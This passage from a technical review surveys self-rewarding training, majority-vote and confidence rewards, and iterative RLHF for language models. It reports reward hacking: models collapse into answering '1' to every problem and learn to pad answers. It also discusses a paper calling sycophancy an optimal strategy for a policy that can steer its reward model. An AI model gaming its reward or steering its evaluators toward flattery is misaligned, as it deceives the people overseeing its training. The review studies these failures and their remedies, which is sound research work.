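In the sourdough example, a late model that writes four versions of the same good page would learn to prefer an even better page to the rambling history of bread that an earlier version of it wrote.

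Each round of Wang and colleagues' method needs two training runs, so they compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. GPT-4o judged Llama 3.1 8B's answers on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | DPO runs | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 0 | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| Self-rewarding, four rounds | 4 | 19.9% | 19.7% |
| Losers from the past only, four rounds | 4 | 25.7% | 29.1% |
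| Past losers and future winners, two rounds | 4 | 27.9% | 29.4% |

Most of the advantage came from the old losing answers. That makes sense if nearly all the current model's answers score well, because that leaves more room for a worse answer than a better one. The method also beat self-rewarding on Qwen2.5-7B (a win rate of 34.0% against 21.5%, corrected for length) and by less on Llama 3.1 70B (38.7% against 35.6%). With a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the uncorrected win rate rose from 3.4% to 8.2% but the corrected rate hardly changed, so that model had mostly learned to write longer answers.

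### Agreement in place of accuracy

Two other methods estimate which of the model's labels are reliable. Neither has correct answers to check the labels against, so both use agreement as the test.

Wang and colleagues' CREAM compares the current model with its predecessor. It is designed for small models that follow judging prompts poorly, so it scores an answer by log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), which measures how much more probable the answer is now than under the initial model, before the supervised stage. The current and previous models each use this score to rank five answers. Kendall's τ measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones, and averaging over all prompts gives a consistency rate C = (τ + 1)/2. The training loss then gives weight C to the label and weight 1 − C to its reverse. If C is 0.9, training pushes the model towards 90% confidence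 in its label, and the loss rises if its confidence goes above that.

CREAM made the loop much more stable. Over six rounds with Llama 3, the average score on five tests of science, common sense and mathematics fell without it from 81.0% after the first self-rewarding round to 68.6% after the fifth. With CREAM, the score peaked at 83.7% and ended at 82.7%. CREAM's rankings were still right no more than 70% of the time. Consistency is also a questionable guide to which labels are correct in early rounds. In the first round, C averaged only 0.39, so the loss gave more weight to the reversed labels than to the original ones.

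Zhou and colleagues compared the preferences a model gives when prompted as a judge with those implied by its DPO reward, which depends on how much more probable training has made each answer. In ordinary self-rewarding with Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on about half of all pairs, as often as they would by chance. The researchers' method penalises disagreement during training and uses only the pairs on which both agree. After three rounds, it had raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 24.9%, while ordinary self-rewarding had left it almost unchanged. The method also subtracts a penalty for length and averages over several judging prompts, so the improvement can't all be credited to agreement. When the researchers repeated the last round without the penalty for disagreement, the model still reached 22.7%.

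### Judging one step at a time

Meta-Rewarding barely improved on its starting model in some subjects, including mathematics. A score out of five for a whole solution gives little information about where the solution went wrong. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the model proposes six candidates for the next step of a solution, compares them in pairs, and continues from the one with the most wins. The best and worst candidates become a preference pair for that step alone.

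With a 72-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.9% to 60.6% over three rounds, while ordinary self-rewarding fell from 57.1% to 55.8%. The averages are less reliable than they look because two of the benchmarks are competitions with only 30 and 40 problems. Eight more correct answers on those two account for about four fifths of the rise. The judge also had substantial outside help at the start. Its first training examples came from a reward model trained on human labels for individual steps, and OpenAI's o1 wrote the explanations and confirmed the verdicts.

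### Biased labels and weak signals

These remedies address two different faults, as the example of a judge that always prefers the longer of two answers shows. Temporal Self-Rewarding would leave that bias in place. The current model still picks every winner and loser, and if it prefers longer answers, the future model will have learned to write them and will supply even longer winners. Something like this seems to have happened when Wang and colleagues ran their method with a separate judge model, AutoJ-13B. From the first round to the second, the win rate rose from 31.3% to 35.4% before correction for length, but fell from 26.6% to 19.9% after it. A stronger training signal moves the model further toward whatever the judge prefers. Wang and colleagues suggest combining their method with judge training, but had not tried it.

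CREAM addresses unstable labels rather than biased ones. If two successive models both favour length, their rankings agree and the label keeps its full weight. The method of Zhou and colleagues has a better chance of catching bias because it uses both a prompted verdict and the reward implied by a change in probability, which can be wrong in different ways. On a standard set of labelled pairs, the verdicts on which both agreed were more accurate than those of either alone. But the implied reward comes from training on the judge's earlier labels, so over several rounds it can acquire the same bias.

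Meta-Rewarding is the most direct attempt to correct the judge, but it can work only where the meta-judge detects the mistake, and it made the judge's overly generous scoring worse. The length rule corrects a known bias because an answer's character count doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but it doesn't help when the judge favours confident or flattering answers. The best protection for step-by-step judging comes from the human labels behind its first examples, but later rounds add no new human labels.

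An outside judge does not necessarily solve the problem either. When Wu and colleagues used Starling-RM-34B, a reward model about four times the size of their own model, to pick the pairs of answers in the first round, the length-controlled win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% using the model's own labels. They suspect that Starling-RM-34B also preferred long answers.

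## What happens when a model's own confidence or majority answer is the reward?

A program can compare the final answers to a mathematics problem, so a model can train itself on such problems without a judge, a rubric or a correct solution. The model solves each problem many times, and training rewards either its most confident solutions or its most frequent answer. These rewards raise accuracy quickly, sometimes almost as quickly as training on the true answers. In most longer runs, the reward then keeps rising while accuracy falls.

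### Confidence and majority vote

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it has a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. Confidence rewards measure how concentrated these distributions are. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare several versions, including:

- log-probability, the average of log π over the tokens the model wrote;
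- negative entropy, which is high when a few tokens hold most of the probability at each position;
- self-certainty, the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's own.

Majority voting ignores these probabilities. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and gives the solution a reward of 1 if that answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise, which works for numerical answers but not for essays.

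Majority voting can provide a useful reward because the most common answer among many samples is usually more accurate than a single sample. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over several answers, the most common of 32 answers will almost always be right, and training on the vote can raise the model's accuracy on that problem to nearly 100%. But if the most common answer is wrong, the same training teaches the model to stop giving the right one.

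### Sharpening

Suppose a problem has three possible answers. The model gives A, which is wrong, with probability 0.5, B, which is right, with probability 0.3, and C, also wrong, with probability 0.2. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy is the reference policy with each answer reweighted by exp(r/β), as in the derivation of DPO. If the reference is the current model π_t and the reward is its own log-probability, then

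π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp( log π_t(y|x) / β ) = π_t(y|x)^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which sum to 0.38, so A's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.66. A majority-vote reward instead multiplies the probability of the most common answer by e^(1/β) before rescaling.

| Round | Log-probability reward: A, B, C | Majority-vote reward: A, B, C |
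|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.73, 0.16, 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.87, 0.11, 0.02 | 0.88, 0.07, 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 |

Neither formula depends on which answer is right, so A wins because it started out more probable. For majority voting, He et al. prove that A's probability converges to 1, provided the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more probable. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and adds that reward hacking results whenever the model's most probable answer is wrong.

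The penalty doesn't stop this, because here it only keeps each model close to the previous one. If it kept each model close to the original instead, the majority-vote reward with β = 1 would leave the probability of A at 0.73. In practice β is often far smaller. Two of the main experiments below use 0.001, and at that value the odds in favour of A could grow by a factor of e^1000 even with the original model as a fixed reference.

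The calculation treats each problem separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one problem at a time with an entropy reward. Over 25 such runs, the model's answer when always choosing the most likely token changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. In the other 22, training only raised the probability of the answer the model already gave. But when they trained it on problems where the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong, it began to solve two other problems it had got wrong before. So sharpening on one problem can help with another, even when the reward favors a wrong answer.

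### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove a theorem about repeated training on the log-probability reward. In each round, the model writes pairs of answers to n prompts and a DPO-style update follows the difference in their log-probabilities. Let y* be the model's own most probable answer to a prompt. The theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives y* a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds, with high probability, that share is at most of order

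(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ],

ignoring logarithmic factors. The symbols stand for the following:

- κ₀ is the average of 1/π₀(y*|x) over prompts for the starting model, so it is 2 if that model always gives its favourite answer half the probability, and very large if it spreads its probability thinly;
- c is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite answer on any prompt in any round;
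- γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up.

The theorem assumes that c and γ are positive, that the model class Π includes the ideal updated policy, and that β is at most of order 1/√n. (One equation in the paper weights the penalty by 1/β, but the paper's training loss matches the formula in the previous section.) The bound falls as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of samples halves it.

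Fu and colleagues also prove that in the hardest cases, a single round has a failure rate at least of order √(κ₀ log|Π| / n), so a model that starts out very unsure needs many samples. They explain that self-rewarding works because the term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, T, so repeated rounds overcome a poor start.

The theorem as stated supports this only weakly. The definition of c covers every round, including the start, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c and the second term in the bracket is never larger than the first. Going from one round to infinitely many therefore reduces the bound by at most half. Defining c without the starting model might give the claim stronger support, but the proof would have to hold under that definition.

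A more basic limit is that the theorem is about confidence, not correctness. A model that becomes certain of the wrong answer A in the example above counts as a success, as does one that gives the same answer to every question. Fu and colleagues describe the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but the bound doesn't rule out such amplification. The theorem also doesn't cover the original self-rewarding experiment, where the reward was a score that the model wrote under a rubric. Unlike a log-probability reward, that score can be high for an answer the model was unlikely to write. Applying the theorem there would require separate evidence that the model gives higher scores to answers it is more likely to write. Calling the outcome an improvement would also require evidence that those more likely answers are better.

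### Training on the majority vote

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested majority voting as a reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematics model from Alibaba. At each step the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that matched the majority answer. A control run rewarded matches with the true answer instead. The test problems came from three competition sets, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, none of which was used in training.

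At its peak, the model trained on majority votes was about twice as accurate as the starting model. On two of the three training sets, 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset and 919 from earlier AIME exams, training on votes worked about as well as training on true answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, the two runs improved at a similar rate at first. The majority-vote run peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the accuracy that the control run, trained on true answers, finally reached. It then declined while the control kept improving.

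As accuracy fell, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. After 1,200 steps the model answered every problem with 1, alongside a string of incoherent tokens. This maximizes the reward, because if all 32 answers are 1, they all match the majority. True accuracy is then the share of problems whose correct answer is 1.

Freezing the labels prevented the collapse. The researchers had the starting model vote once on every problem, then trained against the stored results. Accuracy was comparable to that of the changing vote, and training was much more stable. In this experiment, letting the criterion change along with the model added a risk of collapse and had little benefit.

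Two other remedies kept the majority vote that changes during training. In the first, the researchers used true answers for only 1% of DAPO to tell when accuracy had peaked, so they could stop training there. This preserves the gains but doesn't extend them, because the true answers don't correct the reward. In the second, they trained on the easiest third of DAPO and saw no collapse in three passes through the data. Accuracy came close to what training with true answers on all of DAPO achieved. It made little difference whether they chose the easy problems by true answers or by the size of the majority, so this remedy needs no labels. The average reward soon levelled off at about 0.9, which left little to gain from more agreement. Shafayat and colleagues note that a longer run could still collapse.

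### When the collapse comes

In the experiments by He and colleagues, the rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the product of all the token probabilities made answers very short, because every extra token lowers the product. Entropy rewards led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and lowers the average entropy. The decline was more gradual with self-certainty and majority voting. Tuning changed when collapse happened, but even the most stable settings collapsed at around 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that self-certainty led to collapse in every setting tested, while majority voting gave lasting gains only with a model specialised in mathematics.

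How long training lasted before it failed depended heavily on the starting model. Under majority voting on DAPO, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already trained on worked reasoning, kept the accuracy of its rewards above 80% throughout. It did not collapse for as long as He and colleagues trained it, although they call collapse inevitable. They also found that, among seven models, those that lasted longer under majority voting gained more from ordinary training on true answers. The majority-voting test needs no labels and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training runs, so it is an efficient way to choose a base model.

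Small training sets also prevented collapse. In runs of 600 steps, Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. With 32 problems, its answers to the same problem came to agree almost completely, yet its KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing how it answers others, whereas a large set pushes it towards a general shortcut. If so, these rewards are safer for adapting a model to a small batch of test problems than for training it at scale.

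Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC improved even when the model was trained on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was nearly always wrong. Some of the early gain must therefore come from something other than correct labels. One explanation is that a base model first learns to present its answer in the expected format. That would also explain why Qwen3-4B-Base starts at 71% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, but at only 26% on the much easier GSM8K.

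### Rephrased questions and a slower teacher

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained with the majority vote as its reward. Asked to simplify a fraction and add its numerator and denominator, the model correctly worked out 109/33 and the sum 142, but then gave 0 as its final answer. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a stock answer can win the vote even when the reasoning contradicts it.

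Co-rewarding labels each question using something other than the current model's answers to it. In the first version, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases each problem, and the model in training answers both forms. The majority answer to each form then serves as the label for the other. This adds a test that a sound solution should pass, because rewording a problem shouldn't change its answer.

The second version uses a teacher whose weights are a running average of the model's past weights:

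teacher ← α · teacher + (1 − α) · current model.

The teacher's majority answer becomes the label. Over the run, α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, so the share of the current model mixed into the teacher at each step falls from 1% to 0.01%. A third version combines the teacher with the rephrased questions.

The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Source of reward | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
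|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2% | 21.1% | 4.6% |
| Self-certainty | 68.4% | 35.4% | 8.9% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 40.8% | 9.2% |
| Rephrased questions | 73.8% | 43.8% | 10.6% |
| Slow teacher | 77.8% | 48.5% | 14.3% |
| Both | 79.2% | 49.0% | 15.1% |
| True answers | 83.6% | 52.9% | 20.6% |

Rephrasing prevented collapse when Zhang and colleagues trained on MATH, but not when they trained on DAPO. They suggest that MATH problems may be easier to rephrase in varied ways. Rephrasing also has a simpler weakness, because the same model answers both versions of a question. A model that answers 0 to everything will also answer 0 to the rephrased question, so the two majorities will agree.

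The slow teacher stayed stable on both training sets. With ordinary voting, label accuracy rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, while the teacher's labels kept improving. The teacher was stable partly because it hardly changed. At its final rate, it would need about 7,000 steps to move halfway toward a model that had stopped changing, and these runs lasted only a few hundred. If a stock answer persisted long enough, the teacher would presumably start giving it too.

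Zhang and colleagues also tried a frozen teacher, whose labels did not improve during training. Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO scored 78.0% on MATH500 and 51.7% on AMC with the frozen teacher, and 80.6% and 54.4% with the moving one. This is modest evidence that a changing criterion can help, provided it changes much more slowly than the model it rewards. It also qualifies the result with stored votes, where freezing the labels seemed to do no harm.

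### Three measures of a self-confirming loop

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, separate three faults in self-made rewards. Let r_i be the reward for answer i, r*_i the reward it would get from the true answer (1 or 0), and r̃_i the reward it would get from the model's own samples alone. The measures are

- noise: ρ_noise = average of |r_i − r*_i|;
- self-feedback: ρ_selfbias = 1 − average of |r_i − r̃_i|;
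- skew: ρ_symbias = FN/FP − p/(1 − p), where FN is the total reward wrongly withheld from right answers, FP is the total wrongly given to wrong ones, and p is the share of answers that are right.

A model answers the problem above ten times, giving five As, three Bs and two Cs, and answers an easier problem ten times, getting nine right. Majority voting wrongly rewards the five As, denies reward to the three correct Bs, and makes no mistakes on the easier problem, so noise is 8/20 = 0.4. Self-feedback is 1, the maximum, because the model's own samples fully determine the reward. Twelve of the twenty answers are right, so skew is 3/5 − 12/8 = −0.9. Skew would be zero if majority voting misjudged right and wrong answers at the same rate. A negative value means that it misjudges wrong answers at a higher rate.

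Tan and colleagues tested which reward errors matter most by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on synthetic arithmetic with majority voting and using the true answers to correct some of the rewards. Without corrections, the model reached 57.6% accuracy. Rewarding every correct answer that the vote had rejected raised this to 74.8%. Removing the reward from 30% of the wrongly rewarded answers raised it to 75.4%, and removing it from all of them raised it to 96.0%. When a wrong answer wins the vote, more samples contain it than the correct answer, which may explain part of the difference. But in another experiment that held the amount of noise constant, rewarding wrong answers still did more harm than failing to reward correct ones.

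Their remedy, RLER, trains several models at once and pools their votes. The models start from the same weights and train on different problems, which makes them diverge. With m the pooled majority answer and p̄ the pooled frequency of each answer, the reward for an answer is

r = (1 − α) · p̄(answer) + α · 1[answer = m],

where α is the models' joint confidence in m. When they agree, this is close to an ordinary vote. When they don't, minority answers keep part of the reward, and fewer majority answers enter the update. In the example, B would still earn something. At the end, the method merges the models' weights into a single model.

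Tan and colleagues tested two pooled models against other rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving each method 16 answers per problem. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Average accuracy | Right at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3% | 51.2% |
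| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

RLER recovered most of what the simple vote had lost relative to true answers, and its accuracy varied much less between checkpoints. When a model judged its own solutions in words, accuracy fell to 13.4%.

All the label-free methods lowered the chance of getting at least one right answer in eight attempts. This is expected from sharpening, because a right answer that loses the vote becomes rarer. The effect was larger in arithmetic, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model began with 41.5% average accuracy and found a right answer within 16 attempts in 89.2% of cases. RLER with four models raised average accuracy to 71.5% but lowered the 16-attempt figure to 75.8%. Training with true answers raised both, to 93.2% and 95.5%. The loss isn't universal, since a Llama model trained on a different set of problems improved on both measures.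 But the arithmetic results show that RLER doesn't always nearly match training with true answers, as it did on the six benchmarks.

Most of RLER's advantage in arithmetic came from pooling several models' answers. Simple voting reached 57.4% with one model and 67.6% with four, and RLER's refinements to the reward and to the selection of answers added about four more points. Pooling can't correct mistakes that all the models share, and on the mathematics problems, where two models voted, the pooled majority was at best about five points more accurate than the average model. This lead had shrunk to two points by the end of training.

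He and colleagues tested Countdown, a task in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The model combines given numbers to reach a target, and the same model then checks whether the expression works. Its checking accuracy dropped around step 200, as training exposed weaknesses in the checker, then recovered and stayed above 50%, while true performance kept rising. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. A version tuned to follow instructions succeeded with both, improving from just over 60% to more than 80%.

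## What goes wrong when a policy and its reward model are retrained on each other's output?

Many training pipelines keep a reward model separate from the policy and periodically retrain it on the policy's latest answers. Retraining is meant to correct the reward model's mistakes, but it can also entrench them, because the reward model learns only from the kinds of answer the policy currently writes.

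### Why reward models go out of date

A reward model learns from answers that an earlier policy wrote. Training then moves the policy towards whatever scores well. As the policy's answers become less like those in the reward model's training data, the scores become extrapolations. For example, a reward model that has only compared short answers may have had no chance to learn that 800 words is too many for a simple question. A KL penalty slows this drift, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

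The usual remedy is a loop:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the current reward model scores them.
2. Training makes the high-scoring answers more probable.
3. The new policy answers more prompts, and people, another model or a program label the results.
4. The reward model trains on these labels, and the next round begins.

Meta collected fresh human labels in this way for Llama 2. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) objects that this takes too much human labour to scale. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a different problem, which it calls alignment collapse. The policy exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces those errors. This can happen even if every new label is correct.

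### The term that standard training leaves out

Gauthier and colleagues treat the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters θ, is the leader. The reward model is the follower, and φ*(θ) denotes the parameters it reaches after training fully on the answers that policy θ writes. Let J be the average reward minus the KL penalty. The policy's objective, once retraining is taken into account, is F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)). Since θ appears in it twice, the gradient has two parts:

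∇F = ∇_θ J + (dφ*/dθ)ᵀ ∇_φ J

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. Standard algorithms compute only this part. The second part, the parameter-steering term, measures how a change in the policy's answers would change the retrained reward model, and how that would change the reward.

To rewrite the second part as a reward for individual answers, the paper uses influence functions, a tool from statistics. Suppose the reward model is fully trained, and one answer y to a prompt x then gets slightly more weight in the training data. The influence function I(x,y) gives the direction and rate at which the fitted parameters would move. It equals −H⁻¹∇_φℓ(x,y), where ℓ is the reward model's error on that answer and H is the curvature of its total loss. The parameters move furthest in directions where the loss is flat. Let g be the average gradient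 of the reward with respect to φ over the policy's answers, so that moving φ along g raises the average reward fastest. Maximizing F is then the same as ordinary training on an effective reward:

r̃(x,y) = r_φ(x,y) + ⟨g, I(x,y)⟩

The inner product is positive if training on this answer would raise the reward model's average score for the policy's answers, and negative if it would lower that average.

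Computing H⁻¹ is impractical for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues replace H with the identity and g with the gradient for the answer itself. If the reward model trains on squared error, the correction becomes

−(r_φ − U) ‖∇_φ r_φ‖²

where U is the answer's true quality. Answers that the reward model overrates lose reward, and answers it underrates gain some. They call training with such a correction, multiplied by a coefficient γ, foresighted policy optimization (FPO).

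If the labels are right and retraining will make the reward model accurate on whatever the policy writes, a policy with foresight can maximize true quality by maximizing its reward after retraining. A short-sighted policy moves towards answers that the current reward model overrates. By the time retraining has corrected those scores, the policy has moved on to other overrated answers.

If the labels are consistently wrong, the same argument counts against foresight. A reward model retrained on the verdicts of people who fall for flattery will learn to reward flattery, and the exact steering term favours any answer that raises the future reward model's scores. Gauthier and colleagues describe sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model into overrating it.

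### How correct labels can make an error worse

The paper's simplest simulation replaces answers with points in a 50-dimensional space. People want particular values in three "signal" dimensions and zero in the other 47, which are noise. The reward model is linear, meaning it scores each point by a weighted sum of its coordinates.

A model with two dimensions, one of signal and one of noise, is enough to show the mechanism. Let true quality be 10 exp(−0.3d²), where d is the distance from the ideal point (3, 0). The policy picks the point y that maximizes w·y − 0.1‖y‖², where w holds the reward model's weights and the second term stands in for the KL penalty. This point is always y = 5w. The weights start at (0.32, 0.24), which wrongly rewards noise. The ideal point and starting weights are chosen for easy arithmetic, and the other constants are the paper's.

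The policy's first choice is (1.6, 1.2). The reward model scores it 0.8, but its true quality is 3.61, so retraining raises the score by increasing both weights in the ratio 1.6 to 1.2. They were already in that ratio, so they grow without changing direction, and the policy moves further along the same line.

| Stage | Weights (signal, noise) | Policy's choice | Reward model's score | True quality |
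|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.32, 0.24 | 1.60, 1.20 | 0.80 | 3.61 |
| Best point on the line | 0.38, 0.29 | 1.92, 1.44 | 1.15 | 3.78 |
| Later | 0.48, 0.36 | 2.40, 1.80 | 1.80 | 3.40 |
| End | 0.57, 0.43 | 2.85, 2.13 | 2.53 | 2.53 |

The score triples, while true quality rises slightly and then falls by a third from its peak. The weight on noise nearly doubles even though every label is correct, because noise is present whenever the signal produces quality and the policy never supplies a point that would separate the two. At the end, the reward model scores the policy's choice exactly right, so further retraining corrects nothing. Gauthier and colleagues prove the general result for linear reward models. If the learning rate is small enough and the starting point is suitable, the policy stays on its initial line and settles beyond the best point on it.

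At that end point, the ordinary gradient is zero. With the paper's coefficient of γ = 0.1, the correction has a slope of about −4.6 in the noise direction and −0.4 in the signal direction, so the policy sharply reduces noise. In the full simulation, the standard policy accumulated noise and lost quality, while the corrected policy ended close to the ideal.

But this correction contains U, the true quality. If γ‖∇_φ r_φ‖² equals 1, the corrected reward is r_φ − (r_φ − U) = U, and the reward model drops out. A policy with access to U wouldn't need a reward model, so the simulation is weak evidence that foresight itself helps.

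Gauthier and colleagues therefore also propose a lookahead version, which estimates the correction from the difference between the scores that the current and previous reward models give the same answer. If the last retraining lowered an answer's score from 9 to 7, the correction lowers it further. This would not help the policy in the two-dimensional example, where each retraining changes the weights only along the original line, so the lookahead correction also points along that line. The paper's simulations use only the version with access to U.

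### The test on a language model

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, for 500 steps. At each step, the model generated eight answers of at most 32 tokens to one prompt, then trained on the highest-scoring answer. The standard loop used the reward model's score alone, and the two FPO runs added a correction to that score. The reward model was a small pretrained network, and only its final layer continued to train.

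Preferences came from a frozen copy of the starting Llama model instead of human labellers. This copy favoured answers whose tokens it assigned higher probability, so "true quality" roughly meant how likely the original model was to write the answer. The version of FPO with access to these preferences may have done well partly because they kept it close to the original model.

Qwen3.5-9B, which was not used in the training, then compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

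| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences, against standard loop | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO, against standard loop | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences, against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The lookahead result is the one that matters in practice, but it is only marginally significant. Its p-value is 0.029 on a one-sided test and would be about 0.057 on a two-sided test. However, the lookahead estimate had the right sign in 93% of cases, meaning it agreed with the frozen model about whether the reward model was overconfident.

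The experiment shows only that the judge preferred the corrected models' answers, not that the standard loop collapsed. Gauthier and colleagues don't plot the reward model's score against true quality during the run or compare the trained models with the starting one. The judge's preference may partly be for caution, since it had instructions to punish confident falsehoods. The model trained with true preferences sometimes declined to answer questions that the standard model got right, such as which Gulf state's name begins with "United". Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was about 49% for all three models.

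### When collapse is most likely

The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that it has a single lowest point, and that the reward model trains almost to convergence between policy updates. Neither assumption holds for a large neural network in ordinary use. In a ten-dimensional simulation with a small neural reward model, the researchers found negative curvature in the loss at all 81 points they checked during training. Even so, the simplified correction pointed in nearly the same direction as the version with H⁻¹ (average cosine similarity of 0.96). In the Llama experiment, the reward model took only one training step for every four prompts.

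In the ten-dimensional simulation, the standard loop failed badly when the reward model had two layers of 32 units, but the problem largely disappeared with 256 units per layer. Keeping all past training data also let the small reward model guide the policy close to the ideal, but enlarging its memory from one sample to 500 didn't reliably help.

Both findings fit the worked example, where a linear reward model could not represent a peak in quality and was trained on data from only one line. Using a larger reward model and keeping old data are simpler than FPO, and neither needs an estimate of true quality. It is unclear how large a reward model must be to count as large relative to human preferences about open-ended writing.

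### Mutual-Taught: treating newer answers as better

Shi and colleagues' method, Mutual-Taught, retrains the reward model without any new human labels. It assumes that if training has improved the policy, a new answer is usually better than an old one. Each round has two steps:

1. The policy writes five answers to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. Of the copies saved during training, the method keeps the one that the reward model most often prefers to the previous policy.
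2. The old and new policies answer a separate set of prompts. The reward model trains on pairs in which the new policy's answer counts as the winner.

A filter removes pairs in which the old reward model scores the old answer much higher than the new one. If the standard deviation of its scores is 2, the filter removes a pair whose new answer scores 3 points lower than the old one. It keeps a pair whose new answer scores only 1 point lower, and the new answer still counts as the winner. Training on the pairs that contradict the old reward model can correct its mistakes, but it can also introduce new ones.

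The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and an open reward model of the same size. The control run also trained the policy with DPO for several rounds but kept the reward model frozen. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual-Taught | 23.1% | 38.4% | 54.1% | not run |
| Frozen reward model | 23.1% | 33.6% | 43.4% | 47.2% |

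Mutual-Taught finished seven points ahead of the control, although it used a third of the prompts to train the reward model instead of the policy. Not all of this lead comes from coevolution, because Mutual-Taught was already 4.8 points ahead in the first round, when both loops used the same original reward model. That early lead probably came from how it chose among saved copies. The second round, its first with a retrained reward model, added 15.7 points, compared with 9.8 for the control. As in the original self-rewarding experiment, the coevolution behind the headline result was a single change of judge.

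The evidence that the reward model itself improved is stronger. Shi and colleagues used each version to train Mistral-7B-Instruct, a policy from outside the loop. Its win rate was 42.0% with the original reward model, 45.5% with the first retrained version and 46.8% with the second. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the average score rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. Nearly all of that gain came from reasoning questions, where the score rose from 86.4% to 95.7%.

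This loop uses no outside labels, but the original reward model acts as a partial anchor. Each retraining starts from its weights, and the new training data include pairs that it labelled. Shi and colleagues found that leaving those pairs out made the reward model slightly worse on RewardBench, while using only those pairs lowered the policy's win rate by 6.3 points.

Too many rounds can still make the policy worse. In a longer run with smaller batches of prompts, the policy's win rate rose from 34.7% to 41.0% and then 44.9%, but fell to 40.3% in the fourth round. The reward model still scored the fourth policy above the third on 57.7% of the validation prompts. A stopping rule that required at least 60% detected the decline, but a 55% threshold would have missed it. The researchers took the first round's 63.5% into account when they chose the threshold, and 60% may not suit another model.

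### SPARK: a judge trained on true answers

*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both policy and judge, and trains both roles on problems with known answers. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. Training raises or lowers the probability of each attempt according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

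Ordinary training then discards the attempts, but SPARK reuses them as training exercises in which the model must say whether an attempt is correct, pick the better of two, or repair a wrong one. These exercises need no extra labels because the program has already marked the attempts.

The table shows average scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads both images and text.

| Training | Mathematics | Judging |
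|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 42.0% |
| Answering only | 55.2% | 50.0% |
| Judging only | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| Answering and judging | 56.5% | 52.7% |
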